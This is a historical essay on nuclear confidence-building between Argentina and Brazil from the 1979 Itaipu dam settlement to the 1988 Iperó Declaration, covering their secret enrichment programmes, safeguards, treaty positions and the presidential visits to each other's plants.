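# Nuclear confidence-building between Argentina and Brazil, from the Itaipu settlement to the Iperó Declaration (1979–1988)

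## Two rivals and their nuclear programmes

Argentina and Brazil are the two largest countries in South America, and both governments began building civil nuclear industries in the 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, each was also working in secret on enriching uranium, which can be used to make fuel for power stations or the core of a bomb, and neither let international inspectors see that work. Between 1979 and 1988, they settled a dispute over the Itaipu dam, signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, and finally showed each other's presidents around their enrichment plants. Neither country dismantled anything during this period. Mutual inspections began only after the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to carry them out.

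### Why they were rivals

Much of the evidence on how the two governments saw each other comes from a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro, where retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both sides reviewed declassified cables with historians. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who had advised Brazil's foreign minister in the 1970s, recalled that Brazilian officers had trained on the assumption that "the most likely war scenario came from Argentina", and that diplomats saw Argentina as their main competitor for prestige and influence in Latin America. The armed forces of both countries kept contingency plans for a war.

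Those plans are weaker evidence of hostility than they sound, because general staffs routinely plan for war with neighbours. Kassenova (2014) points out in *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope* that Argentina was Brazil's ally in the last major war in which Brazil took a full part, against Paraguay, which ended in 1870. But the two countries had little contact. Trade was modest, there were no important joint committees, and presidents seldom met. João Figueiredo, the last of Brazil's military presidents, went to Argentina in 1980, the first Brazilian head of state to do so since 1935. A long dispute over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building just upstream of the Argentine border, strained the little contact they had.

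Nuclear technology fitted easily into this competition. According to Kassenova, Brazilian leaders valued it above all as a symbol of modernity that would bring recognition abroad. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified, similarly attributed thirty years of Argentine effort to a need for prestige more than for energy or weapons. Argentina had enough oil for its needs and plenty of untapped hydropower.

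### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.711 per cent, according to *Complejo Tecnológico Pilcaniyeu*, a brochure from Argentina's national atomic energy commission (CNEA). Enrichment raises that share. Power reactors that need enriched fuel use uranium with between 0.85 and 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon takes about 90 per cent.

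Most of the effort of enriching uranium to the 90 per cent level used in bombs comes early. In natural uranium, 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. If, for simplicity, a plant loses none of those seven, its operators must remove 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent, which leaves 175. To reach 20 per cent they must remove 965, which leaves 35, and to reach 90 per cent they must remove about 992, which leaves 8. Operators who have made 20 per cent material have therefore done most of the sorting that a bomb requires, using the same kind of machine.

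An unsafeguarded enrichment plant worries a neighbour because, from outside, a plant for reactor fuel looks much like one for weapon material, and the owner can change the plant's purpose faster than the neighbour can build its own. The neighbour may therefore start building early as a precaution, which the first country then sees as a threat. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma.

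Reprocessing is the other route to a bomb. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs them, using records, seals, cameras and visits. They can detect a diversion but not stop one, and only if the equipment works. The CIA reported that the cameras at Argentina's first nuclear power station were so unreliable that the IAEA noted in 1981 that the reactor had never been under effective safeguards.

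A country can accept safeguards on individual plants, usually because a foreign supplier insists, or on all its nuclear material, known as "full-scope" safeguards. Argentina and Brazil accepted safeguards on the main plants they bought but refused them on the sensitive ones they built themselves, which broke no treaty in force for either country.

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear blast for a civil purpose, such as digging a canal. The device is for practical purposes a bomb, so a state that can set off such an explosion can also make a nuclear weapon. India described its test of May 1974 as peaceful, but this did little to ease concern.

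### Argentina: natural uranium, then a secret plant

Argentina at first avoided uranium enrichment, which officials at its atomic energy commission, CNEA, thought was beyond the country's reach. It chose reactors that use heavy water (water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope, deuterium) to slow neutrons and can therefore run on natural uranium. CNEA turned to nuclear power in 1964 and invited bids after a feasibility study. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*, the West German firm Kraftwerk Union won with an offer to finance the entire cost. Its reactor, Atucha I, reached full operation in 1974 and was the first power reactor in Latin America. A Canadian heavy-water reactor followed at Embalse in 1983.

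Although Argentina used natural uranium, it still needed enriched uranium from the United States for its research reactors and for those it hoped to export. CNEA dates the American cut-off to 1974, while Argentine officials at the Rio conference blamed President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977. In 1978, CNEA set out to enrich uranium itself.

The method was gaseous diffusion. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through porous barriers. Molecules that carry uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly faster. Speed varies with the inverse square root of mass, and the two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352 units, so the ratio of their speeds is √(352/349), or about 1.004. Each pass can therefore improve the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most 0.4 per cent, and a useful plant needs hundreds of passes. The CIA described a plant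 of 1,840 stages, which would need about 9.5 megawatts of electricity.

INVAP, a company that CNEA owned jointly with the province of Río Negro, did the work. Its engineers first experimented with aluminium oxide barriers. They then built a small pilot plant in the Bariloche area, using equipment bought in Western Europe through dummy companies, and later a larger plant at Pilcaniyeu, 60 kilometres from Bariloche. When Argentina made the project public in November 1983, Carlos Castro Madero, who had led CNEA under the military government, said the target was 500 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

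That was a long way from what existed. Two years later the CIA judged that the Argentines had achieved a proof of principle, but did not expect the plant to be fully operational before 1987 or 1988. If that forecast was right, the plant was at most just coming into full use when Brazil's president toured it in July 1987. The design also had about 700 fewer stages than it would need to reach weapons grade in one continuous run, though operators could have reached that level by feeding the product through again.

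From 1979 CNEA was also building a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, again without safeguards. It was designed to produce 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the CIA estimated was enough for two or three nuclear explosives. But the only spent fuel available to the plant came from Atucha I and Embalse, and the safeguards on that fuel also covered any plutonium extracted from it. The CIA's analysts concluded that Argentina could have the essentials for making unsafeguarded weapon material by 1990, but said they had no evidence that it meant to build a weapon.

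### Brazil: purchases, then the parallel programme

Brazil began by buying an American reactor. In 1971 CNEN, its national nuclear energy commission, arranged for Westinghouse to build Angra 1, which runs on enriched uranium. The United States guaranteed the fuel supply but withdrew the guarantee a few years later. According to Kassenova, Brazilian officials concluded from this that they needed the whole fuel cycle at home. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply it, along with up to eight reactors.

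The German deal disappointed the Brazilians. Under American pressure, West Germany would hand over only one enrichment technique, the jet nozzle, which drives the gas round a tight curve so that the heavier molecules swing outwards. Nobody had yet made it work on an industrial scale. Carlos Feu Alvim, later the first Brazilian secretary of ABACC, told Kassenova that it worked badly and would have been uneconomical even at best. The relevant plants also came under safeguards.

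From 1979 Brazil ran a second, secret effort, the parallel programme, which CNEN coordinated while each of the armed services pursued its own approach. The army chose graphite reactors, which suit plutonium production. The air force researched laser enrichment and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), reportedly also worked on weapon design and a test site. The navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine and built centrifuges at IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, and it uses far less electricity than diffusion. The navy's work occupied 60 engineers and 120 technicians, and only four-star admirals knew all of it. Mallea and colleagues report that much of the money for the parallel programme came from trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil.

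Only the navy developed a working enrichment method. The historian Matias Spektor found that the military proposed a weapons option to Brazil's leaders at least three times and never got approval. Kassenova reports other archival work that traces those proposals to groups in the air force. This matters for interpreting the navy's centrifuge work, because the proposals for a bomb came from a different service.

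Accounts differ on when Brazil first enriched uranium, mostly because they date different events. The navy's team had its first centrifuge in 1981, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*, though Kassenova counts two by that year. The article *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program* dates the first milligrams of enriched uranium to 1982. By 1984 nine centrifuges were running at IPEN. Brazil announced its success publicly on 27 September 1987, about five years after the first laboratory enrichment. The industrial plant at Aramar, the navy's research centre in Iperó, began operating on 8 April 1988. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, neither IPEN nor Aramar is believed to have produced weapons-grade uranium.

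NTI repeats an estimate that Argentina was ten years ahead. That may be fair for power reactors, but it cannot be right for enrichment, because the Brazilian navy had its first result before Argentina had announced anything.

### Why both stayed outside the treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. It requires all other members to renounce nuclear weapons, accept full-scope safeguards, and give up peaceful nuclear explosions of their own. Argentina and Brazil refused to sign. According to Mallea and colleagues, officials in both countries thought the rules would keep them on the margins of the nuclear world while protecting the great powers and their export industries. The CIA's *Brazil's Nuclear Program* said Brazil refused on "nationalistic grounds", which is roughly the same explanation in less sympathetic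 terms. American estimates from 1983 and 1985, published by the Wilson Center, emphasise Brazil's pursuit of technological autonomy and its leaders' indifference to pressure for safeguards.

Foreign observers could not tell from the complaint about fairness whether a government merely disliked unequal treaties or wanted to keep a weapons option open, because either kind of government would have made the complaint in exactly the same words.

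The fairness argument is also weaker against the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, since it gives no state in the region a privilege over any other. Argentina and Brazil both signed it but kept it from binding them fully. The treaty took effect for a country only when every eligible state had ratified it and the outside powers had joined its protocols, unless the country waived those conditions. Most governments waived them. Brazil ratified in 1968 without the waiver, and Argentina did not ratify. Both also read the treaty as permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, a reading the United States rejected. They joined the Tlatelolco system in full only in 1994, and the NPT in 1995 (Argentina) and 1998 (Brazil). In the 1980s, therefore, neither was legally required to open its enrichment plant to outsiders.

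### The steps from 1979 to 1988

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988) reproduces the joint declarations of the civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil. Mallea and colleagues give the dates of the earlier steps and the visits.

- October 1979: Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle the dispute over the Itaipu dam.
- May 1980: the two military governments sign their first agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, in Buenos Aires.
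- November 1985: Alfonsín and Sarney sign a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu and create a joint working group.
- December 1986: in Brasília they sign a second declaration and a protocol on joint projects, including safeguards techniques.
- July 1987: Sarney visits the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the presidents sign a declaration at Viedma.
- April 1988: Alfonsín visits Aramar, and the Iperó Declaration turns the working group into a standing committee.

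Historians explain this sequence in three main ways. Some argue that the rapprochement began under the generals, who settled the dam dispute and signed a nuclear agreement before either country returned to civilian rule. Others credit Alfonsín and Sarney, who built trust by reciprocating each other's gestures. A third view is that neither side had much fear to overcome, because neither had seriously expected the other to build a bomb.

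## The view that cooperation began under the generals

The view that cooperation began under the generals rests first on dates. When the two countries signed their nuclear agreement in May 1980, seven months after settling the dam dispute, General Jorge Videla's junta ruled Argentina, and Brazil would not have a civilian president for another five years. Mallea and colleagues also conclude that cooperation came before democracy, though democracy deepened it. They warn that the retired negotiators tend to remember the process as smoother than it appears in the cables.

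### One river, two dams

In 1973 Brazil and Paraguay agreed to build the Itaipu dam on the stretch of the Paraná that they share. Argentina and Paraguay were planning another dam, Corpus, downstream. A dam's output depends partly on how far the water falls, which is the difference between the water levels above and below the dam. The lake behind Corpus would reach back to the foot of Itaipu, so every metre added to Corpus would take a metre off Itaipu's fall.

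The figures come from Da Rosa, in *Economics, Politics, and Hydroelectric Power*. Itaipu's designers planned a fall of 120 metres, with the water at its foot 100 metres above sea level. Below Corpus, a third dam, Yacyretá, needed its lake at 82 metres. That left Corpus a fall of 18 metres, too little to justify building it. Argentina wanted the water between Itaipu and Corpus at 130 metres. In effect the two dams had to share a fixed drop of 138 metres:

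| Water level between the dams | Fall at Itaipu | Fall at Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (Itaipu's design) | 120 m | 18 m |
| 105 m (1979 agreement) | 115 m | 23 m |
| 130 m (Argentina's proposal) | 90 m | 48 m |

Argentina argued that its proposal would raise the total output of the two dams, presumably because nobody would build an 18-metre Corpus dam and that dam's share of the drop would go unused. But water at 130 metres would have flooded Itaipu's generators, which were planned for about the 100-metre level, and construction was already under way.

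The two governments also disagreed about the law on shared rivers. Argentina held that a country must consult its neighbours before altering one, while Brazil held that a state could use its own stretch freely unless that state itself judged that it was harming others. Their delegations argued over this at the United Nations for years. Some influential Argentines talked of Itaipu as a "water bomb" that Brazil could release onto the plains below.

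### What each side conceded in October 1979

The agreement of 19 October 1979 (in English in the International Water Law Project's *Argentina-Brazil-Paraguay*, 1979) set the normal maximum level at Corpus at 105 metres. Itaipu could run at full power, with 18 turbines of 700 megawatts each and a flow of about 12,600 cubic metres a second. But where the three countries meet, its operators had to keep the river level from changing by more than 50 centimetres in an hour or two metres in a day, and normally had to keep the surface speed to two metres a second or less. The hourly and daily limits could increase by a fifth in unfavourable water conditions. Changing the level at Corpus, the river limits or the turbine figures required talks among all three governments.

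The hourly limit was less exact than it looks. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who worked on energy at the Brazilian foreign ministry, recalled that by the end the negotiators were arguing over 50 centimetres, which was also their margin of error.

Argentina got five of the thirty extra metres it had asked for. On Da Rosa's figures, those five metres increased the fall at Corpus by more than a quarter and reduced Itaipu's by about 4 per cent. Brazil accepted limits on how it ran Itaipu and settled for 18 turbines, although its mines minister, Shigeaki Ueki, had wanted 20. It also accepted Argentina as a party to an agreement about a dam it had treated as a matter between itself and Paraguay.

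They compromised on the legal dispute. Neither the state where the harm began nor the state that complained of it could decide alone how serious it was. The English text uses "major" harm, while the Spanish text published by COMIP (1979), the Argentine-Paraguayan commission for the river, uses *sensible*, which is closer to "appreciable" and sets a lower threshold.

Many Argentines disliked the result, and the extra metres brought them little benefit. Corpus was still being planned in the late 1980s, according to Country Studies' *Itaipú, Yacyretá, and Corpus*.

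### Why the dam came first

Ernesto Geisel, Brazil's president until March 1979, wanted to settle the dispute with Argentina over the Itaipu dam before turning to nuclear cooperation. Oscar Camilión, Argentina's ambassador in Brasília from 1976, told the Rio conference that the political side of the Brazilian foreign ministry was sure nothing else could progress until the dam dispute was settled. Castro Neves agreed that this was the policy, but recalled that the ministry's economic officials had argued the opposite, that a nuclear agreement would make the dam matter less.

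The dam was probably not the only obstacle. In September 1976 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of CNEA, proposed a joint declaration to dispel doubts about the two nuclear programmes. In notes written that November, Paulo Nogueira Batista, the head of Nuclebrás, the state company that handled the German reactor deal, explained why Brazil was not interested, without mentioning Itaipu. Brazilian officials preferred to concentrate on the German deal and doubted that Argentina would ever buy much from their nuclear industry. The retired negotiators may have overstated the dam's importance when they recalled these events in 2012.

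João Figueiredo took office in March 1979, determined to settle the dam dispute within a year. He had lived in Buenos Aires as a boy while his father was in exile there, and Argentine diplomats found him far warmer than Geisel. Rubens Ricupero, then a senior official in the foreign ministry's Americas department, thought only the change of president could explain the quick settlement. Castro Neves pointed out that Geisel's negotiators had left the text practically finished. They can both be right, because the agreement still needed a president who wanted to sign it.

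### The engineers and their drafts

Technical contacts between the two countries preceded the Itaipu settlement. In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, Jorge Cosentino, the director of Argentina's Atucha I power station, received a delegation from Brazil's Superior War College. Castro Neves, then a junior diplomat in Buenos Aires, had a list of questions from Brazilian technicians about how long the fuel stayed in the reactor and how often the operators replaced it. The questions bore on weapons, because fuel removed early yields plutonium better suited to a bomb. After five or six of them, Cosentino told him not to worry, since Argentina was not building a bomb. He also told his guests that safeguards covered the whole plant, and invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn any details they wanted.

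Regular exchanges between CNEA and CNEN officials began in January 1977. Castro Madero already knew his Brazilian counterpart, Hervásio de Carvalho, because both served on the IAEA Board of Governors.

A formal agreement took much longer. Mallea and colleagues found four failed drafts in the archives, three proposed by Brazil (in 1967, 1972 and 1979) and one by CNEA (in 1974). In August 1979 an Argentine diplomat, Héctor Subiza, put forward another draft, reasoning that the German programme had slowed and left Brazilian technicians underused.

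The generals were not responsible for all of these contacts. The Atucha tour and the Argentine draft of 1974 both took place under the elected governments that ruled Argentina from 1973 until the coup of March 1976. The contacts continued after the coup, which suggests that good relations between the engineers did not depend much on either kind of government.

### A common grievance against Washington

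In March 1978 President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred American nuclear exports to countries that had not accepted full-scope safeguards. The law hurt Argentina and Brazil, which had both counted on American enriched uranium, Argentina partly for a research reactor it was building in Peru. Lampreia, then at the Brazilian foreign ministry, believed that Carter's envoys had also tried to set Argentina against Brazil to push Brazil into the NPT. Years later Warren Christopher, one of the envoys, told Lampreia that the mission to Brazil had been the biggest mistake of his life.

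Castro Madero expected other Western suppliers to follow the American example. According to Roberto Ornstein, CNEA's head of international affairs from 1979, Castro Madero thought the only defence was to convince the world that neither Argentina nor Brazil had a military programme, and that they could do this only by working together. If so, Argentina meant the 1980 agreement to reassure Washington at least as much as Brazil.

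American pressure gave Argentina and Brazil a reason to side with each other, but it also made both nuclear programmes more secretive, even towards each other. Argentina started its hidden enrichment project in June 1978, three months after Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, and Brazil's parallel programme followed in 1979.

In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, visited Buenos Aires and Brasília and suggested that the two countries renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's facilities, outside the NPT. The Brazilian foreign ministry immediately dismissed the idea. The Argentines liked it, and in the following years they repeatedly tried to interest Brazil in mutual inspections.

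### The agreement of May 1980

Foreign ministers Carlos Pastor and Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro signed the nuclear cooperation agreement on 17 May 1980, during Figueiredo's visit to Buenos Aires. It listed eight areas of cooperation, including exchanges of experts and academic staff and joint working groups for research projects. Ornstein remembered strong resistance in both armies, which the two presidents overrode.

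CNEA and CNEN signed a companion accord to carry the agreement out. A second accord, between CNEA and Nuclebrás, contained the actual business. At the conference recorded by Mallea and colleagues, Ornstein went through its four projects:

- Argentina lent CNEN natural uranium for a year, then renewed the loan. CNEN repaid it with interest, also in uranium.
- Nuclep, a Brazilian maker of heavy components, built the base of the pressure vessel for Atucha II, Argentina's next power reactor. CNEA had to press Siemens, which had planned to manufacture it elsewhere.
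- CNEA offered to sell Brazil a technique for extracting uranium from ore. Argentine geologists studied the Brazilian deposit and told the buyers that the technique would not work there.
- CNEA offered tubes of zircaloy, the alloy that encases reactor fuel, for Angra 1. Nobody had consulted Furnas, the company that ran the plant, and it refused to test them.

Two of the four worked. Ornstein later told the same conference that the 1980 accords "never produced anything concrete", which seems inconsistent with a uranium loan that Brazil repaid and a reactor vessel with a Brazilian base.

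None of these four projects involved the work that might have worried a neighbour. Nogueira Batista had suggested that Brazil enrich uranium for Argentina's research reactors, but this was not among them. The agreement provided for no inspections and contained no non-proliferation clause, and each country was hiding an enrichment project on the day the ministers signed it. It was a weak confidence-building measure because it did not let either side see anything it needed to see. Its value was political, in that it put two military presidents publicly behind nuclear cooperation when both armies had doubts.

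### From the Falklands War to the renunciation proposal

Relations kept improving while soldiers governed both countries. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil grounded British bombers that had landed there to refuel, and it represented Argentina's interests in London after Argentina and Britain broke off relations. Ricupero thought these actions did a lot to reduce old suspicions, particularly among the military.

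In November 1983 General Reynaldo Bignone, the last head of Argentina's military government, wrote to Figueiredo that Argentina could now enrich uranium. He sent the letter before the public announcement on 18 November, and Brazil heard before the United States did. Alfonsín had won the election but not yet taken office, and when CNEA consulted him he chose to leave the announcement to the outgoing government. Figueiredo replied that he was pleased. The letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could build a nuclear weapon.

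Brazilian officials appreciated the gesture, but Argentina gave up little by making it. CNEA had kept the project secret for five years, and Bignone told Figueiredo only what was about to become public. Castro Neves recalled that the news still surprised officials in Brasília, although they soon decided that the plant was too limited to threaten Brazil.

According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, Brazil's Saraiva Guerreiro met Alfonsín's incoming foreign minister, Dante Caputo, on 3 December 1983 and suggested a joint declaration that neither country intended to make nuclear explosives. The declaration would have given up the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which both governments had defended since the Tlatelolco negotiations. The diplomats Roberto Abdenur of Brazil and Jorge Sábato of Argentina worked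 on the idea from 1984, and Alfonsín accepted it.

The proposal was the most ambitious nuclear offer of the period so far, and it came from a military government, but it then stalled in Brasília. Figueiredo reacted well but asked the bodies involved in Brazil's nuclear programme to examine it. According to the Wilson Center account, these bodies approved in principle but had reservations about the timing and about how others might later interpret the declaration. Mallea and colleagues say instead that the foreign ministry found no support at all and had to withdraw. In any case, Abdenur and Sábato had planned the declaration for a meeting between Alfonsín and Figueiredo that never took place.

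### Two other explanations

Charles Kupchan, whose argument Mallea and colleagues summarise, attributes the rapprochement to Argentine weakness, saying that Argentina accommodated Brazil because it could not risk another enemy. This fits the dam settlement well. In late 1978 Argentina was close to war with Chile, its economy was in trouble, and foreign governments were condemning the junta for its human rights abuses. Itaipu was already under construction, so delay favoured Brazil, and five metres out of thirty looks like the result one would expect given Argentina's weak position.

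Argentine weakness explains the nuclear side less well. Argentina was the stronger nuclear partner in most respects, with a working power station, spare uranium to lend and tubes to sell. Brazil made three of the four early proposals for an agreement and suggested renouncing nuclear explosions. The generals in Brasília also felt weak, with rising inflation, a growing foreign debt and a weakening hold on the country. Weakness on both sides, together with American pressure on both, explains the 1980 agreement better than Argentine weakness alone.

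According to Mallea and colleagues, Etel Solingen argues that the key breakthroughs came only after the two countries had moved to civilian government. They reply that the 1980 agreement came before that. It did, but it is doubtful that the agreement was a key breakthrough, since it included no inspections and both sides were hiding enrichment projects when they signed it. The two countries stopped treating each other as opponents under the generals, but neither opened a secret plant to the other during that time.

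The renunciation proposal gives Solingen some further support, since Argentina's elected government accepted it and officials under Brazil's military government held it up. But civilian rule was not enough to bring about renunciation, because both countries had civilian presidents from March 1985 and did not renounce peaceful nuclear explosions until the start of the 1990s.

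## The view that Alfonsín and Sarney built the trust

Alfonsín and Sarney showed each other their countries' enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, which the generals had not done. Nicholas Wheeler, a political scientist who helped organise the Rio conference, gives much of the credit to the relationship between the two men. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that leaders can convince a rival that their intentions are peaceful, and that scholars have missed how because they studied states and individuals rather than the bond between two leaders. He and the historian Matias Spektor apply this idea to Argentina and Brazil in the University of Birmingham's *How Brazil and Argentina defused their nuclear rivalry*. They argue that Alfonsín pressed for openness, Sarney resisted, and a series of meetings built enough trust to make mutual inspections possible. They accept that the return to democracy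 and a shared dislike of American pressure also helped.

The best witness for this view is Rubens Ricupero, who advised Sarney on foreign affairs until 1987. He told the conference that officials knew at the time they were doing "confidence building", used that phrase, and kept looking for new ways to reinforce it. He also thought that relations with Argentina would have been correct but not much more under Tancredo Neves, whom Brazil's electoral college had chosen as president. Sarney was in office only because Tancredo fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died. Castro Neves, by then on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, told a story that fits this. Before the inauguration, Tancredo took Rex Nazaré, the head of CNEN, into a garden and asked whether Brazil was ready to react if the Argentines did something unacceptable.

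There is less evidence that the two presidents were close. Ricupero thought Sarney's friendship was sincere, and that both men recognised they shared the problems of inflation, foreign debt and restless armed forces. But they did not write to each other regularly, Sarney spoke little Spanish, and Alfonsín had difficulty with Sarney's Portuguese. They met more regularly after leaving office. Mallea and colleagues describe them as "not particularly friendly" and also as having a strong emotional connection, and Ricupero's details fit the first description better. If the two men came to trust each other while in office, it was probably because of what they did at a few meetings.

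One way to judge those gestures is to ask how damaging each would have been to a government secretly planning a bomb. The more damaging it would have been, the more the other side could learn from it.

### Foz do Iguaçu, November 1985

Argentina made the first proposal in May 1985, two months after Sarney took office, when foreign minister Dante Caputo suggested to his Brazilian counterpart, Olavo Setúbal, that the two countries set up mutual safeguards and renounce peaceful nuclear explosions. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, Argentina wanted to reassure both sides that neither was about to make a nuclear explosive, to protect each country's industrial secrets, and to bring the two nuclear industries together. Setúbal was receptive and promised to consult the rest of his government.

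Argentina had a further motive, according to Roberto Ornstein of CNEA. It wanted a better nuclear reputation but would not accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, and he saw an agreement with Brazil as the only solution. Brazilian diplomats similarly suspected that Argentina hoped to use Brazil to make its enrichment programme respectable. These motives do not make the offer insincere, because mutual safeguards would have exposed a weapons programme, and a government that had one would have been unwise to propose them.

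Argentina repeated the proposal in a draft declaration for the presidents' first meeting, held on 29 and 30 November 1985 in the border towns of Puerto Iguazú and Foz do Iguaçu. The draft, the *Brazil-Argentina Foz do Iguaçu Joint Declaration on Regional Nuclear Policy* (1985), would have committed both countries to "a system of mutual guarantees" that all their nuclear materials, equipment and facilities served only peaceful purposes, with no exception for the enrichment plants.

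Brazil refused. Castro Neves explained that the armed services and civilian agencies running its nuclear projects would each accept safeguards on the others' projects but not on their own. Sarney could not easily overrule them because the electoral college had not chosen him for president and he depended on the army's support. Alfonsín had more freedom because defeat in the Falklands had discredited the Argentine armed forces.

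The Brazilians suggested a joint working group instead, and the presidents agreed. The signed text, which the IAEA circulated with the later declarations, placed the group under the two foreign ministries, with members from the nuclear commissions and companies. Its tasks were to foster relations, promote nuclear technology and "create mechanisms" to protect peace, security and development in the region. The ministries had 120 days to convene it. The negotiators also cited the growing difficulty of buying nuclear materials and equipment abroad as a reason to cooperate, which the Argentine draft had not done.

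Argentina had asked for inspections and got a committee instead, though the vague phrase about mechanisms left room to raise inspections again. Argentine officials seem to have understood why Brazil could not go faster. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said they knew their Brazilian counterparts disagreed among themselves.

The gesture people remembered from Foz was Alfonsín's visit to the Itaipu dam. Both sides claim the idea. In the Argentine version, Alfonsín suggested the visit as soon as he landed. Sarney always said that he had invited Alfonsín, against others' advice. Ricupero thought that Alfonsín had mentioned it and that Sarney, who took it up at once, later came to believe the idea had been his own.

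A president planning a bomb could have toured the dam without harming his plans, so the visit was not evidence of Argentina's nuclear intentions. It hurt Alfonsín politically, because he was publicly accepting the 1979 settlement, which many Argentines disliked. Saracho, who had flown in with him, thought that the visit meant the dispute was over for good and that it had created the confidence to move on to other matters.

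The presidents also had an audience abroad. In the *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives* (United Nations, 1986), the two countries' ambassadors jointly asked the Secretary-General to circulate the declaration.

### The protocols of 1986

On 29 July 1986, in Buenos Aires, the presidents signed the *Acta para la integración argentino-brasileña*, a programme of economic integration with twelve protocols on subjects from machinery to aircraft. Brazil made a real concession by committing itself to buy at least 1.375 million tonnes of Argentine wheat in 1987, rising to 2 million in 1991. Ricupero recalled that Setúbal had come back from Buenos Aires in 1985 convinced that only Sarney could correct the trade imbalance, because the Brazilian agencies that bought oil and wheat did not want to buy more from Argentina. Sarney called the ministers together himself. Ricupero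 insisted that the nuclear progress would have been impossible without the wider improvement in relations. If he was right, the wheat may have mattered as much to Argentina as anything Brazil did in the nuclear field.

Protocol 11, signed three months after Chernobyl, dealt with nuclear accidents. The two governments committed to working towards a system of prompt notification. Either could ask the other for help, and the country receiving help would stay in charge of the operation. CNEA and CNEN had until 30 January 1987 to agree on procedures. The text covered accidents anywhere in either country, with no exception for plants outside safeguards. It was soon useful: in September 1987 an abandoned radiotherapy source poisoned people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, and Argentina sent two specialists in radiation injuries and one in radioactive waste.

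The presidents met again in Brasília on 10 December 1986. In a joint declaration they promised more visits and exchanges of information, closer coordination in international forums, and stronger mechanisms for keeping nuclear technology peaceful, though they did not describe any. They also signed Protocol 17, which listed seven areas of joint work:

- high-density fuel for research reactors;
- instruments and detectors, which each country could buy from the other on preferential terms;
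- enrichment of stable isotopes;
- nuclear and plasma physics;
- safeguards techniques;
- a study of a demonstration fast reactor;
- ways of testing nuclear materials without damaging them.

Two of these were less sensitive than they sound. Stable isotopes do not decay, which excludes uranium, so neither side had to discuss its enrichment plant. The safeguards work was to develop techniques in light of each country's existing IAEA commitments, and did not extend inspections to any new plant. Still, it gave engineers from both countries a reason to work together on methods that mutual inspections would need.

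The fast reactor was the most ambitious item. Such a reactor uses fast neutrons and can make more plutonium from uranium-238 than it consumes. Ornstein recalled that CNEA imagined ten years of joint design work on paper, followed by a prototype that both countries would pay for. But Brazil had only a couple of specialists in fast reactors, budgets were short even for travel, and neither government committed to a project of that size, so the plan gradually lapsed.

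Argentine scientists also visited IPEN in December 1986. It is unclear whether they saw the navy's centrifuges there.

### Pilcaniyeu and Viedma, July 1987

Alfonsín next invited Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. According to the Wilson Center, he did so after a Brazilian newspaper reported on shafts apparently dug for a nuclear test, and he knew that Pilcaniyeu worried Brazil. Saracho said that the idea was Alfonsín's, that the foreign ministry backed it immediately, and that CNEA raised no objection. The invitation therefore carried little risk at home, but Argentina might reveal its plant and see nothing in return.

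Sarney arrived in Patagonia in winter with a party of about a hundred. Balbino writes in *Cooperación nuclear argentino brasileña 1985-2015* that Brazilian experts saw the most sensitive parts of the plant with their Argentine counterparts. The technicians answered questions, though Ornstein doubted that the presidents could follow much of what they said. He said that visitors on such tours generally had unlimited access in both countries, but that the hosts withheld some commercially valuable details of how they made the equipment. They showed enough to give the other side a thorough idea of a plant's size and capacity.

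A plant's size and capacity matter more to a worried neighbour than its manufacturing secrets. If Argentina had built a much larger plant than it had announced, the Brazilian experts would have had a good chance of noticing. But only continuing safeguards could have shown them what the plant did after their tour.

Wheeler asked at the conference whether Alfonsín had opened Pilcaniyeu to get a look at the Brazilian plants. Saracho replied that Argentine officials expected Brazil to reciprocate at some point, but that this was not the main reason. Alfonsín belonged to a group of six leaders who were urging the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm, and he thought Argentina should set an example. The invitation put pressure on Brazil to reciprocate without anyone having to ask. Castro Neves remembered the first reaction in Brasília as "we will have to open Aramar", followed by some worry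 that the Brazilian plant would look less impressive.

Accepting the invitation was therefore riskier for Sarney than issuing it had been for Alfonsín. Mallea and colleagues report that Nazaré feared growing demands for openness and advised Sarney against reciprocating. Castro Neves, who knew Nazaré, thought Nazaré worried less about Argentine visitors than about losing his position as the leading figure in Brazil's nuclear programme.

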